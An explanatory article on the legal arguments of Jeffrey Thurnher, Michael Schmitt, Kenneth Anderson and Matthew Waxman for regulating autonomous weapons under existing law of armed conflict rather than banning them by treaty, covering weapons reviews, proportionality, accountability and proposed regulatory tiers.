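# Jeffrey S. Thurnher and the US legal case for regulating autonomous weapons instead of banning them

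## Who Thurnher is and what was in dispute in 2012

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Since about 2012, lawyers, soldiers and campaigners have argued over whether states should prohibit such weapons by treaty or govern them with the existing law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law), the treaty and customary rules on how wars may be fought. Jeffrey S. Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, was an early advocate of relying on existing law, and he made the case with Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College. Two law professors, Kenneth Anderson of American University and Matthew Waxman of Columbia, reached a similar conclusion in separate work.

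Thurnher is a judge advocate, a uniformed lawyer in the US military. When he began writing about autonomous weapons, he was a major teaching in the International Law Department of the Naval War College. By the next year he was a lieutenant colonel. He had been a military intelligence officer before that, and his legal posts have included brigade judge advocate in Afghanistan and NATO legal adviser in Germany. An undated Articles of War profile, *COL Jeffrey S. Thurnher*, lists him as a colonel and Staff Judge Advocate (the senior legal adviser) of the 82d Airborne Division at Fort Bragg.

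Thurnher has published only a few works on autonomous weapons, beginning with *No One at the Controls* (2012) in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. In 2013 he published a brief guide to the law for the American Society of International Law and, with Schmitt, a fifty-page article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*. He then wrote book chapters, the latest of which seems to be one from 2018 on precautions in attack, written while he was serving in the Army's Office of the Judge Advocate General. He concluded there that the use of autonomous weapons would likely be lawful "under many circumstances", a little more guarded than the "vast majority of circumstances" he wrote of in 2012. From 2013 on, he included the usual notice that the views were his own and not the Pentagon's.

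### Which weapons the argument was about

The definition above comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's November 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. In his first article, which is slightly older, Thurnher instead used the term "lethal autonomous robots," which he meant to cover machines on land, in the air, and on or under the sea.

Many weapons in service are already partly autonomous. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, used familiar examples to distinguish them from fully autonomous weapons. A "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous because a pilot chooses the target, which the missile then locks on to and attacks without further help. The Patriot air defence system is human-supervised because it can select and engage incoming missiles by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A fully autonomous weapon needs no human to choose its targets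 or supervise it. Human Rights Watch, the campaigning organisation on the other side of the dispute, described the same three classes as having humans "in", "on" and "out of" the loop.

The last two differ little. The Pentagon's definition counts human-supervised systems as autonomous, and Schmitt and Thurnher conceded that the only substantive difference is that a person monitors the supervised system and can override it. In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) pointed out that even an old-fashioned landmine might count as autonomous if "select" means no more than "triggered". They set mines aside and discussed only weapons designed to choose among targets.

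In 2012 both the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch accepted that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and Thurnher adopted the writer P. W. Singer's forecast that they would be the norm on the battlefield within twenty years. They were first used sooner than that. The legal scholar Heller (2023) found that weapons with a fully autonomous mode had been used offensively in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh within a three-year span, and by both sides in Ukraine.

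### The rules in play

Two bodies of rules apply. Weapons law covers whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, however it is used; biological weapons are the standard example. Targeting law covers whether a particular use of a lawful weapon is lawful. For example, a rifle is a lawful weapon, but shooting a prisoner with it is a crime.

In *The Law That Applies to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Thurnher (2013) singled out three duties under targeting law. Distinction requires a force to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty to take feasible precautions requires a force to take practicable steps to verify its target and reduce harm to civilians, which can include choosing a different weapon. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, codifies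 all three. The United States never joined it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds every state.

A weapons review is a state's own legal check of a new weapon before it goes into use. Article 36 of the same treaty requires one, and Thurnher held that customary law requires it of non-members too. In the US Army, judge advocates in a division of the Judge Advocate General's office carry out the reviews, as Articles of War's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* explains. They can reject a weapon; Anderson and Waxman (2012), in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, reported from their own interviews that US military lawyers had rejected blinding lasers. Thurnher therefore came to autonomous weapons from a profession that expects to examine new weapons one at a time, and a treaty against a whole class of them conflicts with that practice.

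### The article of October 2012

*No One at the Controls* appeared in the last quarter of 2012. Thurnher wrote it for operational commanders, the officers who plan and run campaigns. He argued that the law would permit lethal autonomous robots in most circumstances, but that commanders would be wise to put extra controls on the robots.

Thurnher began with the technology. US forces had fewer than 50 unmanned aircraft in 2000 and more than 7,000 a decade later. He looked to civilian machines for signs of what was coming. IBM's Watson had beaten human contestants on the quiz show *Jeopardy* in February 2011, and seven of Google's driverless cars had covered about 140,000 miles in California with only sporadic human help. He was impressed that both learned from data. But neither had to tell a fighter from a bystander, which is the ability his legal argument depends on most. For that, he relied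 on image recognition that he expected future weapons to have.

Thurnher's military reasons for wanting autonomous weapons were staffing, speed and jamming. A remotely piloted aircraft takes scores of people to operate, from pilots to intelligence analysts, and he expected budget cuts to shrink the force that supplies them. Future battles might move too fast for human controllers, leaving an army without autonomous weapons unable to compete with an enemy that had them. He named China among the states already building systems with autonomous features. Adversaries were also getting better at cyber-attacks and at jamming satellite links, and a drone that depends on a distant operator cannot finish its mission once it loses the link. The 2013 article with Schmitt repeats these reasons in nearly the same words.

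The legal part assesses the robots against four principles: military necessity (force must serve a military purpose), distinction, proportionality, and the ban on unnecessary suffering. Thurnher thought most of the difficulty would disappear because commanders would choose the missions and program the permitted kinds of target beforehand. He even thought robots could have an advantage over soldiers when the enemy wears no uniform, because a robot has no instinct of self-preservation and a commander can order it to hold fire until someone shoots at it. He was more troubled by proportionality. The law compares such judgments with those of a reasonable commander, and he admitted it was unclear whether a machine's estimate of what is "excessive" could ever meet that standard. He proposed that the commander set a limit on civilian casualties in advance.

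Thurnher also answered four objections from people who already wanted a ban:

- The law assumes that a human makes the decision to kill. He replied that it had adapted to submarines, helicopters and nuclear weapons and could adapt again.
- Nobody could be held to account for a robot's unlawful attack. He replied that the state would be responsible, and that the law did not demand an individual culprit.
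- Some weapons, such as blinding lasers, are too abhorrent to allow. He replied that the robots would fire ordinary munitions and that only the control over them was new.
- A robot cannot weigh proportionality "holistically". He replied that the law asks for a balance of advantage against harm and nothing more holistic than that.

He called these objections strong and the legal questions unresolved, so he proposed control measures. He said commanders should make sure that the robot's algorithms include the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may fire), tactical directives and any limits set by individual nations, and that changes reach the robot quickly. If a robot cannot receive updates while deployed, as may happen under water, commanders must be able to recall and reprogram it.

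Thurnher also recommended restricting where the robots fight and in what kind of war. He suggested places with few civilians, such as the deep sea or Korea's Demilitarized Zone, and particularly high-value targets. He preferred high-intensity wars against a declared enemy force, whose members can be targeted because they belong to it. In a counterinsurgency, the right to shoot more often depends on what a person is doing, which is much harder for a machine to judge. He thought it might be best not to use the robots there, or in emergencies when the proposed target is not on a preset list.

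Finally, Thurnher argued that every robot should have a human override that can shut it down or recall it immediately, and triggers that make it stop and request guidance. If it predicts more civilian harm than the preset limit allows, it must consult the command before it fires. He added that the person who responds needs a clear picture of the situation and must not approve requests automatically.

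These last controls are hard to reconcile with his military reasons. Recall and consultation both need a working link and a human who can keep up, and Thurnher wanted autonomous weapons largely because he expected to have neither. A robot out of contact could lawfully and safely hold its fire whenever a trigger applies, but it would then fail in some of the situations that justify building it. Limits that a programmer sets before launch avoid this problem, as do limits on place and type of conflict, but they leave a fairly narrow range of uses. His closing advice was much bolder. He said the United States should "fully commit itself" to the technology or risk seeing its rivals pull ahead, and he had in mind Chinese jamming and swarms of Iranian patrol boats. He also offered the controls only as prudence, because in his view the law already permitted most uses without them.

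### The demand for a ban

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*. Its central claim was that fully autonomous weapons would put civilians at greater risk of death or injury. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, its legal argument was that such robots could not comply with the principles of military necessity, distinction and proportionality, and might also breach the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that keeps people under the protection of humanity and public conscience where no specific rule covers them. The report also claimed that the weapons would remove non-legal safeguards, such as soldiers' capacity for compassion. Human Rights Watch therefore wanted a treaty that would pre-emptively ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, none of which were yet in service.

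A few days later, on 21 November, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which set conditions for developing such weapons but did not rule them out. In January 2013, Thurnher presented the two documents as the opening positions of a legal debate. In April 2013, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, including Human Rights Watch, launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign called for "urgent action to preemptively ban lethal robot weapons" able to attack without human intervention, in a statement quoted in Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*. More than forty organisations eventually joined.

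Only part of the American case was a reply to all this. Thurnher's first article came out a month before *Losing Humanity*. Anderson and Waxman's essay appeared in the magazine *Policy Review* in December 2012, but they had circulated a draft dated 5 April. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), an Opinio Juris blog post announcing their next paper, they explained that the essay had not been mainly about a ban because the killer robots campaign did not yet exist. That is a fair description of the essay's emphasis, but they had already dismissed prohibitory treaties in the April draft as "unworkable as well as ethically questionable". Thurnher, Anderson and Waxman had therefore taken their side before the best-known demand for a ban appeared. Schmitt's essay on the subject came afterwards, as a reply to *Losing Humanity*.

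The dispute over distinction was still going on in December 2025, when the *Texas National Security Review* published *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, which argues that critics misunderstand the principle and define autonomous weapons too broadly.

### Two pairs of authors

Schmitt and Thurnher were close colleagues in the department Schmitt chaired, and their joint article grew partly out of an essay Schmitt had written alone in response to Human Rights Watch. Schmitt also influenced Thurnher's own work. Thurnher's 2012 article discusses its four principles one after another, without separating the lawfulness of a weapon from the lawfulness of its use. By January 2013 he had organized his analysis around that distinction, citing Schmitt's forthcoming essay for it.

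Schmitt and Thurnher had looser ties to Anderson and Waxman. Thurnher cited Anderson and Waxman's April draft twice in 2012, once for the moral objection to removing humans from the decision and once to support his answer on accountability. *Out of the Loop* lists their *Policy Review* essay among earlier writings on the subject. In a 2014 article in the Naval War College's own law series, Anderson and colleagues cited Schmitt and Thurnher on the automated defences already in service. Their co-author, Daniel Reisner, had headed the international law department of the Israel Defense Forces. Thurnher does not appear to have published anything with Anderson or Waxman.

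Others may thus call the four a "school" because they share a conclusion and cite one another to some extent. Later writers do group them. Radin (2017), in an article on armed groups, cites both pairs in a single footnote. Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, described a debate with two sides since 2012, one for regulation under existing law and one for a pre-emptive ban. This puts all four on the same side but does not make them a group. Some of the similarity also comes from shared sources. Both pairs drew on the same few books, notably Singer's *Wired for War* and Armin Krishnan's *Killer Robots*, and would have met many of the same scenarios and objections there.

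## How Thurnher and Schmitt test whether an autonomous weapon is lawful

*Out of the Loop* contains the fullest version of the legal case. Schmitt and Thurnher accused Human Rights Watch of conflating weapons law with targeting law, and so treating an argument against some uses of autonomous weapons as an argument against all of them. They applied the two bodies of law separately, and a weapon has to pass both tests before a commander may use it. Schmitt (2013) had made the same accusation a little earlier in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. He also challenged supporters of a ban by arguing that if no autonomous weapon could meet the standards Human Rights Watch cited, customary law would already prohibit them all, even without a treaty.

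### First test: the weapon itself

A weapon is unlawful in itself (per se) if it causes combatants unnecessary suffering, if nobody can aim it at a military target, or if nobody can control its effects.

The rule on suffering concerns what a munition does to the body, not how the attacker chose the target, so autonomy makes no difference to it. In his January 2013 guide, Thurnher gave the example of a warhead filled with glass, which makes wounds needlessly hard to treat. An aircraft carrying such warheads would be unlawful whether it was autonomous or piloted. Whether a weapon's effects are uncontrollable also depends on its payload. Disease spreads beyond the soldiers it infects, so no autonomous system could lawfully carry a biological weapon. An autonomous cyber weapon would also be unlawful if its malware was likely to spread into civilian networks and cause physical damage.

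The rule on aiming is the contested one. Schmitt and Thurnher explained it with the SCUD missiles that Iraq launched in the Gulf War of 1990–91. The SCUD was too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city reliably, so Iraq acted unlawfully when it fired SCUDs at cities. But Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert, and some did strike very large military bases without seriously endangering civilians. The missile itself was therefore a lawful weapon. On this reading, a weapon breaks the rule only if a force could not use it in any circumstances without putting civilians at excessive risk.

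A system that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier may therefore still be lawful. A force could send it against a tank formation in remote desert, or launch it from warships on the high seas far from shipping routes, because no civilians would be there. A system's lawfulness here depends on the use its makers intend. An anti-personnel system designed for cities is unlawful per se if it cannot distinguish fighters from residents. The desert system needs a limit on its range, endurance or programmed area to keep it away from towns. It arguably also needs a time limit, since few places stay free of civilians.

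Human Rights Watch had objected that autonomous weapons could not sense or interpret the difference between soldiers and civilians, particularly when fighters wear no uniform, and could not read a person's intentions. Thurnher and Schmitt replied that this would make some uses unlawful, but not the weapon itself. They also argued that modern sensors can assess an object's shape, speed and material, intercept its communications and watch it for long periods. Human crews already fire missiles at aircraft beyond visual range, and people make mistakes even at close range. In 1994, American F-15 pilots made a close visual pass of two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and mistook them for Iraqi ones. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

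These cases show that human judgment is fallible, but not that a machine would have judged better. The *Vincennes* computers got one measurement right, but identifying the aircraft as an airliner was a further step. The listed sensors would also help more with tanks than with people, since a farmer and a guerrilla can have the same size, speed and temperature. The better argument is that the law cannot demand more of an autonomous weapon than of a human-operated one. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* likewise argues that critics hold these systems to a standard that is not in the principle as formulated in law.

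Human Rights Watch also argued that robots would lack the compassion that can restrain soldiers from killing civilians, and that a dictator could turn robots on his own people without fear of mutiny. Schmitt and Thurnher replied in 2013 that emotion also drives atrocities, citing Rwanda, the Balkans, Darfur and Afghanistan. Later critics make a different objection. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise both the people who use them and the people they target, and that authorisation and routine make this worse. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) applies the psychologist Herbert Kelman's work to argue more strongly that systematic killing is unavoidable without a total ban. Schmitt and Thurnher's reply compares a calm machine with an enraged soldier, so it does not address how institutions come to kill. But a theory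 about human perpetrators is weak support for the claim that such killing is unavoidable, and neither of the later arguments bears on whether a weapon is unlawful per se.

### How much the first test settles

Almost any broad class of weapon will pass a test that requires only one possible lawful use, and even the SCUD missile passes it. Schmitt and Thurnher thought an autonomous weapon was very unlikely to fail, and considered the rules on use more relevant. Their conclusion defeats the claim that existing law already prohibits all autonomous weapons, but it is of very little help to a government deciding whether to buy a particular system or whether a new treaty would be wise.

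Their reading of the rule is also open to question. Additional Protocol I prohibits weapons that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". A system that attacks whatever it finds in an empty desert hits only military targets because no civilians are there, and it is debatable whether anyone has directed it at a specific objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes this body of law, takes a stricter view and warns that a lack of control over effects may make some autonomous weapons indiscriminate by nature (ICRC 2026).

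The standard can also become stricter. In a footnote, Schmitt and Thurnher observed that many of the bombs dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today, because weapons have become more accurate. By the same logic, a system that cannot recognise civilians might pass the test now but fail it once most comparable weapons can recognise them.

Considering a weapon's intended use makes the test somewhat stricter, but the state that develops the weapon decides what that use is. If a military says a system is for use in deserts and later sends it into a town, only targeting law applies. Weapons reviews do little to solve this problem. Reviewers normally leave out proportionality and precautions because both depend on the circumstances of an attack, and Thurnher and Schmitt doubted that reviews would impede the development of autonomous weapons as a class.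 The case-by-case legal check that US military lawyers rely on therefore mainly covers the requirements that are easiest to meet.

The empty battlefield has become a less typical example. In 2013 Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that no such weapon had moved past the design stage. Heller describes two drones that can attack without human intervention, the Ukrainian Punisher and the Russian Lancet, which circles a set area and then attacks a preselected target. The legal scholar Sari (2026) expects machine learning to spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of target and to places where civilians are present.

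### Second test: the tank and the civilian

Distinction, the first of the rules on use, requires a force to use the sensors it has. If a system can tell military from civilian aircraft, its operators must turn that function on where airliners might be flying.

Proportionality is harder. Human Rights Watch said that it "requires more than a balancing of quantitative data" and that no programmer could reproduce the human judgment involved. Schmitt and Thurnher were confident that a machine could estimate civilian harm, because US forces already do this with a set procedure that considers a weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. But military advantage depends on the state of the war, and they did not expect machines to make robust assessments of it soon. For example, an attack on a command post that would kill five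 civilians brings more advantage early in a conflict than when the enemy is close to defeat.

Their solution was to have a person set the target's value in advance. For a system that hunts tanks, someone decides before launch how much civilian harm destroying one tank would generally justify, and enters that as a limit. Thurnher and Schmitt suggested that one civilian death per tank would generally be reasonable in high-intensity war. When the system finds a tank, it estimates the civilian harm an attack would cause and holds its fire if the estimate exceeds the limit. With a limit of one, it would not attack a tank parked beside a house if it estimated that the attack would kill two civilians inside. The commander must still judge whether the limit suits the battle. If the war has reached a stage where destroying a tank does not justify any civilian deaths, and the limit cannot be changed,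 the commander must not use the system.

An adjustable limit would make the system more useful. Operators could change it before launch or by remote link, and later models might change it themselves according to rules. Thurnher and Schmitt thought it reasonable to tolerate more harm when attacking a tank in a large concentration than a tank alone, and to consider whether a tank was heading towards or away from the front.

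The scheme is workable within limits, partly because the law requires only a reasonable judgment based on what the attacker knew at the time. An attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths, a number the target would justify, does not break the rule if fifteen people die. But a limit per tank does not limit the total. A system that found twenty tanks could kill twenty civilians without exceeding the limit for any one tank, even though nobody had decided that the whole operation was worth twenty lives. Thurnher and Schmitt agreed with Human Rights Watch more than their tone suggests, since neither side expected the machine to weigh lives against military advantage. The two sides disagreed about whether a person's judgment of what tanks are generally worth can replace a judgment about a particular tank at the time of the attack.

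### Doubt

An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Some doubt is permissible, but the attack becomes unlawful once a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances would hesitate. Schmitt and Thurnher proposed handling doubt much like proportionality, by assigning numerical values to what the sensors detect, though they called the programming "highly challenging". A small figure that might be a child would sharply reduce the probability that the target is a combatant, while a weapon in hand or a missile launch would raise it. The system would hold fire once doubt reached a preset level, which could be higher on a "hot" battlefield than in a quiet area.

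Thurnher returned to doubt in a later chapter, *Means and Methods of the Future* (2015), where he treated it as one of the two aspects of targeting that autonomy affects most. He restricted the chapter to wars between states, which leaves out insurgencies and civil wars, where soldiers often have the most trouble telling who is a fighter. Schmitt later complicated the idea of a preset doubt level. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) described a tendency to treat the certainty an attack requires as a particular threshold. A machine with one fixed doubt setting would have that tendency built in. Schmitt and Schauss offered their own framework for thinking about uncertainty.

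### Judgment before launch

Several scholars had argued that autonomous weapons cannot comply with the law because so much of it depends on subjective judgment. In January 2013 Thurnher wrote that one of the biggest challenges might be how the systems would reasonably decide whether an attacker had taken every feasible precaution. Later that year he and Schmitt argued that the systems would not have to make such decisions. People would make them earlier, when they program the weapon and when a commander orders it into battle. The weapon would then apply those decisions as limits, much as soldiers apply rules of engagement.

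The lawfulness of an attack therefore depends mostly on the decision to launch, which becomes harder to justify as time passes. A pilot can sometimes reconsider until the moment of impact, but most autonomous weapons keep the settings they had at launch or at the last remote update. The older those settings are, the greater the risk of an attack the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable it generally was to send the weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher gave the example of "pattern of life" analysis, the study of how people in an area usually move and behave. A commander might rely on such a study to treat a road as free of civilians at night. That assumption may be sound for the next few hours, but it could be badly wrong a week later if displaced families have started to use the road. They set no maximum period, but they noted that under water, or where an enemy is jamming communications,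 launch will probably be the last chance for human input.

Other lawyers have taken different positions on the human judgment required. Mary Ellen O'Connell, whom Thurnher quoted in his 2015 chapter, wanted a person to decide "at or very near the time of the lethal impact". The ICRC accepts that assessment happens in advance but makes it much more demanding. Because the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, the commander must assess the lawfulness of every strike it might make. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* concludes that the law does not currently require human judgment in selecting and attacking targets. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, is closest to the 2013 position. He found that autonomous weapons could be lawful in many situations if states follow steps like NATO's and humans keep deciding when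 and how to use them. He thanked Thurnher, among others, for comments.

The 2013 position relies on the commander's ability to predict what the weapon will do, which is hard to reconcile with Schmitt and Thurnher's forecast of weapons that would adapt and learn from their surroundings. A commander can assess fixed settings before launch, but will find it harder to predict the behaviour of a system that changes afterwards. Schmitt and Thurnher hedged by saying that humans would keep making the subjective decisions unless artificial intelligence changed radically. They also dismissed the idea that robots would "go rogue" as a Hollywood invention, but accepted that a system could malfunction or that an enemy might hack it and take control.

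Thurnher was more guarded when he wrote alone. In 2014 he wrote that as autonomous weapons came into use, the law might need further development on subjective judgment in targeting and on responsibility for what the weapons do. He still thought early human decisions could satisfy the law. But his doubts matter because the case against a treaty depends on existing rules being adequate.

### The duty to choose the less harmful weapon

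The duty to take precautions produces the strongest restriction in the article. Some of its requirements are simple. If a scouting drone would help confirm where enemy forces are, and commanders can spare one, they must use it before they launch the autonomous weapon. If cutting transmission lines would disrupt the enemy's command system as effectively as bombing electrical substations, with less danger to civilians, they must cut the lines.

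Schmitt and Thurnher held that an attacker may not use an autonomous weapon if an available human-controlled system would cause less civilian harm without reducing the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk. This rule goes further than proportionality because it can prohibit an attack even when the expected civilian harm is not excessive. It also avoids the argument about whether machines can exercise judgment, because it depends on how much civilian harm each available weapon would cause.

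The rule can also favour autonomous weapons. By 2014 Thurnher was arguing that the law could require a force to use one if it had better sensors than any available manned aircraft, or carried non-lethal weapons that the aircraft lacked. He and Schmitt had already argued against a ban on the grounds that, if a treaty removed the better weapon, a commander could lawfully attack with the worse one and more civilians would die.

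How much the rule restrains anyone depends on its two exceptions, which are also the main military reasons for having autonomous weapons. An autonomous system nearly always puts its operator at less risk than a piloted aircraft does, and it is more likely than a remotely piloted one to succeed under jamming. A commander who prefers the autonomous weapon can therefore often invoke one of the exceptions. Thurnher and Schmitt conceded that the rule has "a fair degree of elasticity." It also requires comparing expected civilian harm, which is hard to do for a weapon with no combat record.

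Thurnher devoted a chapter of *Dehumanization of Warfare* (2018) to precautions. It covers five duties: to verify the target, to suspend or cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful, to give effective warning, to choose between possible targets, and to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm. He accepted that questions about precautions "raise valid concerns". The duty to cancel is an obvious concern for a weapon out of contact, because only the machine can detect that circumstances have changed.

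### Military necessity and the Martens Clause

Human Rights Watch also relied on military necessity, giving the example of a robot that keeps attacking someone who is no longer fighting. Schmitt and Thurnher replied that necessity is a principle underlying the law as a whole, not a separate rule, and that the law already prohibits attacks on people who have surrendered or are out of action.

Thurnher and Schmitt disagreed more deeply with Human Rights Watch about the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899 and appeals to humanity and public conscience. Human Rights Watch wanted weapons reviews to apply the clause, so that a weapon could fail because it offends public conscience. Thurnher and Schmitt read it as a fallback for gaps in the law. They argued that so many treaties and customary rules now govern weapons that one which satisfied them all would be extremely unlikely to breach the clause.

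Their reading fits the opening words of the clause, which limit it to cases that treaties do not cover, but it means the clause would hardly ever apply, because distinction and proportionality already cover every weapon. They also quoted the International Court of Justice as saying that the clause had been an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology, which is hard to reconcile with so small a role. The Human Rights Watch reading gives the clause too much effect, because it would let reviewers reject a weapon based on public feeling that no state had turned into a rule.

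### Who is accountable

Human Rights Watch held that there was "no fair and effective way" to assign legal responsibility for a fully autonomous weapon's unlawful acts. In 2012 Thurnher had answered this kind of objection by arguing that the state would be responsible and that the law did not require an individual culprit. In *Out of the Loop* he and Schmitt argued instead that humans will always be accountable for using the weapons. The two answers are compatible, but the second is a much stronger claim because it concerns what the law can achieve, rather than only what it requires.

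Thurnher and Schmitt listed people whom a court could convict. Anyone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is liable. An operator is liable for sending a system that cannot recognise civilians into an area where they are mixed with fighters. Superiors are liable if they ordered the attack, if they knew about it beforehand and failed to stop it, or if they learned of it later and took no action against those responsible. Designers are liable only if they built the system specifically to commit a war crime.

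Everyone on this list has done something wrong. Responsibility is harder to assign when the commander's decision was reasonable and the settings suited the battle, but the weapon still killed civilians whom no one expected it to attack. Thurnher and Schmitt judge commanders by whether their decisions were reasonable, so by that standard no one has committed a crime. They could fairly answer that the same is true when a guided missile malfunctions. That comparison is less convincing when the weapon works as designed and selects the wrong target, because a soldier who made that choice might have been held responsible.

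Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) described the weapons at issue as ones that operate "without meaningful human control over individual attacks". This wording identifies the weakness in the 2013 answer, which holds a person responsible for the launch but not necessarily for each strike that follows. In 2014 Thurnher proposed judging whether the decision to deploy the weapon and the time expected to pass before it strikes were both reasonable. A commander who left a weapon active for too long would fail this test. If both were reasonable, the state would still be responsible, as he had said in 2012, but nobody could be prosecuted.

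## Why Anderson and Waxman preferred evolving rules to a ban treaty

States could agree to prohibit all autonomous weapons even if existing law permits some of them. Anderson and Waxman gave most of their attention to that choice, and their main answer is the essay *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published in April 2013 by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. In a Lawfare post that year, they wrote that the question was how to regulate autonomous weapons, not whether to. By regulation they meant states applying the existing law of armed conflict and gradually working out what it requires of these weapons, not a new binding treaty.

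### No clear line to prohibit

Anderson and Waxman expected automation to advance in small steps. They gave the example of an armed robot that scouts for infantry in a town. At first it might look for signs of enemy weapons and alert a soldier, who decides whether to fire. A later version might attack unless the soldier vetoes it. The next might attack on its own, needing permission only when the estimated civilian harm exceeds a set level. If the enemy can jam the radio link, the army has a reason to remove the soldier from the decision altogether. None of these changes is obviously the one a treaty should forbid.

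The human role can also shrink while the machine stays the same, as when a supervisor has too little time or information to judge a proposed attack. Anderson and colleagues added in 2014 that engineers who can build a weapon with a human override can probably reprogram it to work without one. An observer could hardly tell the two versions apart without knowing how the force trains its operators and uses the weapon. Anderson and colleagues concluded that states could easily get around a ban and would struggle to enforce one. They also found the proposed wording unclear. A ban on "lethal decision making" by machines, for example, leaves open whether a machine may attack a tank with a crew inside.

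This argument is stronger on enforcement than on definition. Anderson and Waxman also needed a definition, because they wanted weapons reviewers to give autonomous systems special scrutiny, and they used the Pentagon's. But misclassifying a weapon matters less if it leads only to an unnecessary review.

### Who would join, and what a ban would cost

Anderson and Waxman also thought that the states most likely to build autonomous weapons would have the least reason to join a ban or comply with it, and that civilian industry would go on developing the same technology for cars and surgery. They pointed out that legal prohibitions on submarines and military aircraft had eroded once the weapons proved useful. They accepted that the ban on poison gas had held up well, but considered the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines an exception. For much the same reasons, they objected to a moratorium,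 which the UN expert Christof Heyns had proposed.

On humanitarian grounds, they argued that autonomous weapons might eventually spare civilians, and that a ban on development would prevent anyone from finding out. They did not claim to know that the weapons would be more precise. In 2014, Anderson and colleagues used the war in Libya to show how speed can help. NATO asked for American drones because its piloted jets were reportedly too slow, and could not stay overhead long enough, to hit moving vehicles accurately in a city full of civilians. The less time passes between identifying a target and attacking it, the less likely civilians are to have come near. But people piloted those drones remotely, so the example provides little evidence about the benefit of removing the human.

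Some critics feared that leaders would be more willing to go to war if weapons reduced the risk to soldiers and civilians. Anderson and Waxman replied that withholding this protection to restrain politicians would treat the people at risk as hostages. Their reply is fair if the number of wars stays the same, but it does not account for people who would die in a war that leaders would otherwise have avoided.

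In the Hoover essay, Anderson and Waxman also warned that "Autonomous and unlawful is easy". They imagined that someone, perhaps in China or Russia, would sell a weapon for urban fighting that shoots at whoever is firing and cannot take account of civilians. The United States would refuse to use it but might have to fight against it, and the speed required could push American defences towards more autonomy. They concluded that Washington needed standards for judging other countries' weapons as well as its own. The scenario also complicates their case, because it is an arms race, which is one of the things supporters of a ban want to prevent.

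### Rules that start with weapons reviews

Anderson and Waxman were wary even of a treaty that would only restrict the weapons. They argued that detailed rules would soon be out of date and that rules vague enough to last would give little guidance. They wanted the United States to begin with its own weapons reviews and bring lawyers in at the research stage. If lawyers arrive after engineers have settled the design and the government has spent the money, they may justify the weapon instead of examining it. The United States would then state its principles publicly and develop common standards with its NATO and Asian allies. Those standards might later become the basis for export controls.

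The plan depends on openness, because other states cannot adopt standards they have never seen. Anderson and Waxman told the US government to resist "impulses toward secrecy". They accepted that it could not publish most test results, but wanted it to share them with allies and to disclose how it reviews weapons and which standards and metrics it uses. They repeated the demand in *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S.*, a short article for a general audience in The New Republic. Their reason was partly US self-interest, since other states or campaigners would shape expectations if the government stayed silent. They admitted that defence officials would be inclined to say little or nothing.

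### The three tiers of 2014

With Reisner, they turned this into a proposal for rules at three levels, which they wanted to advance together.

They thought states would probably need some kind of international instrument "eventually". At a minimum, it would confirm that existing law governs autonomous weapons, that the weapons are not inherently illegal, and that states must review them. It could also set out what commanders must know before using one, and require design features such as a kill switch or minimum sensors. It might be a stand-alone agreement or a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. The authors leaned towards something like the *Tallinn Manual*, but with more involvement by states. A group of experts wrote that guide to the law of cyber warfare for a NATO centre, and Schmitt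 edited it.

Each state would adopt its own rules on the same matters, publishing its general policy and keeping sensitive details secret. Anderson and Waxman cited Directive 3000.09 as a step in this direction.

The third level consists of the arms industry and the armed forces. Companies need to know what they may build, and militaries need operating procedures and rules of engagement. Lawyers and engineers would also have to turn legal duties into tests, which might set a maximum rate at which a system mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. The authors wanted these groups involved in the national and international discussions too, because they often understand the practical problems best.

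Anderson and Waxman would therefore postpone a treaty until states have largely agreed in practice, on the theory that states will not comply with rules they have not already accepted. The weakness of this proposal is that nothing forces states to agree. It sets no deadline, and a state that dislikes an emerging standard can ignore it.

### What changed in 2017

In their 2017 handbook chapter, Anderson and Waxman kept the proposal but put more emphasis on waiting. They wanted "an extended period of gestation at the national level" before any treaty, with the United States and its allies leading informal talks. They expected states to speak more freely outside negotiations, and called the approach "unapologetically state-centric".

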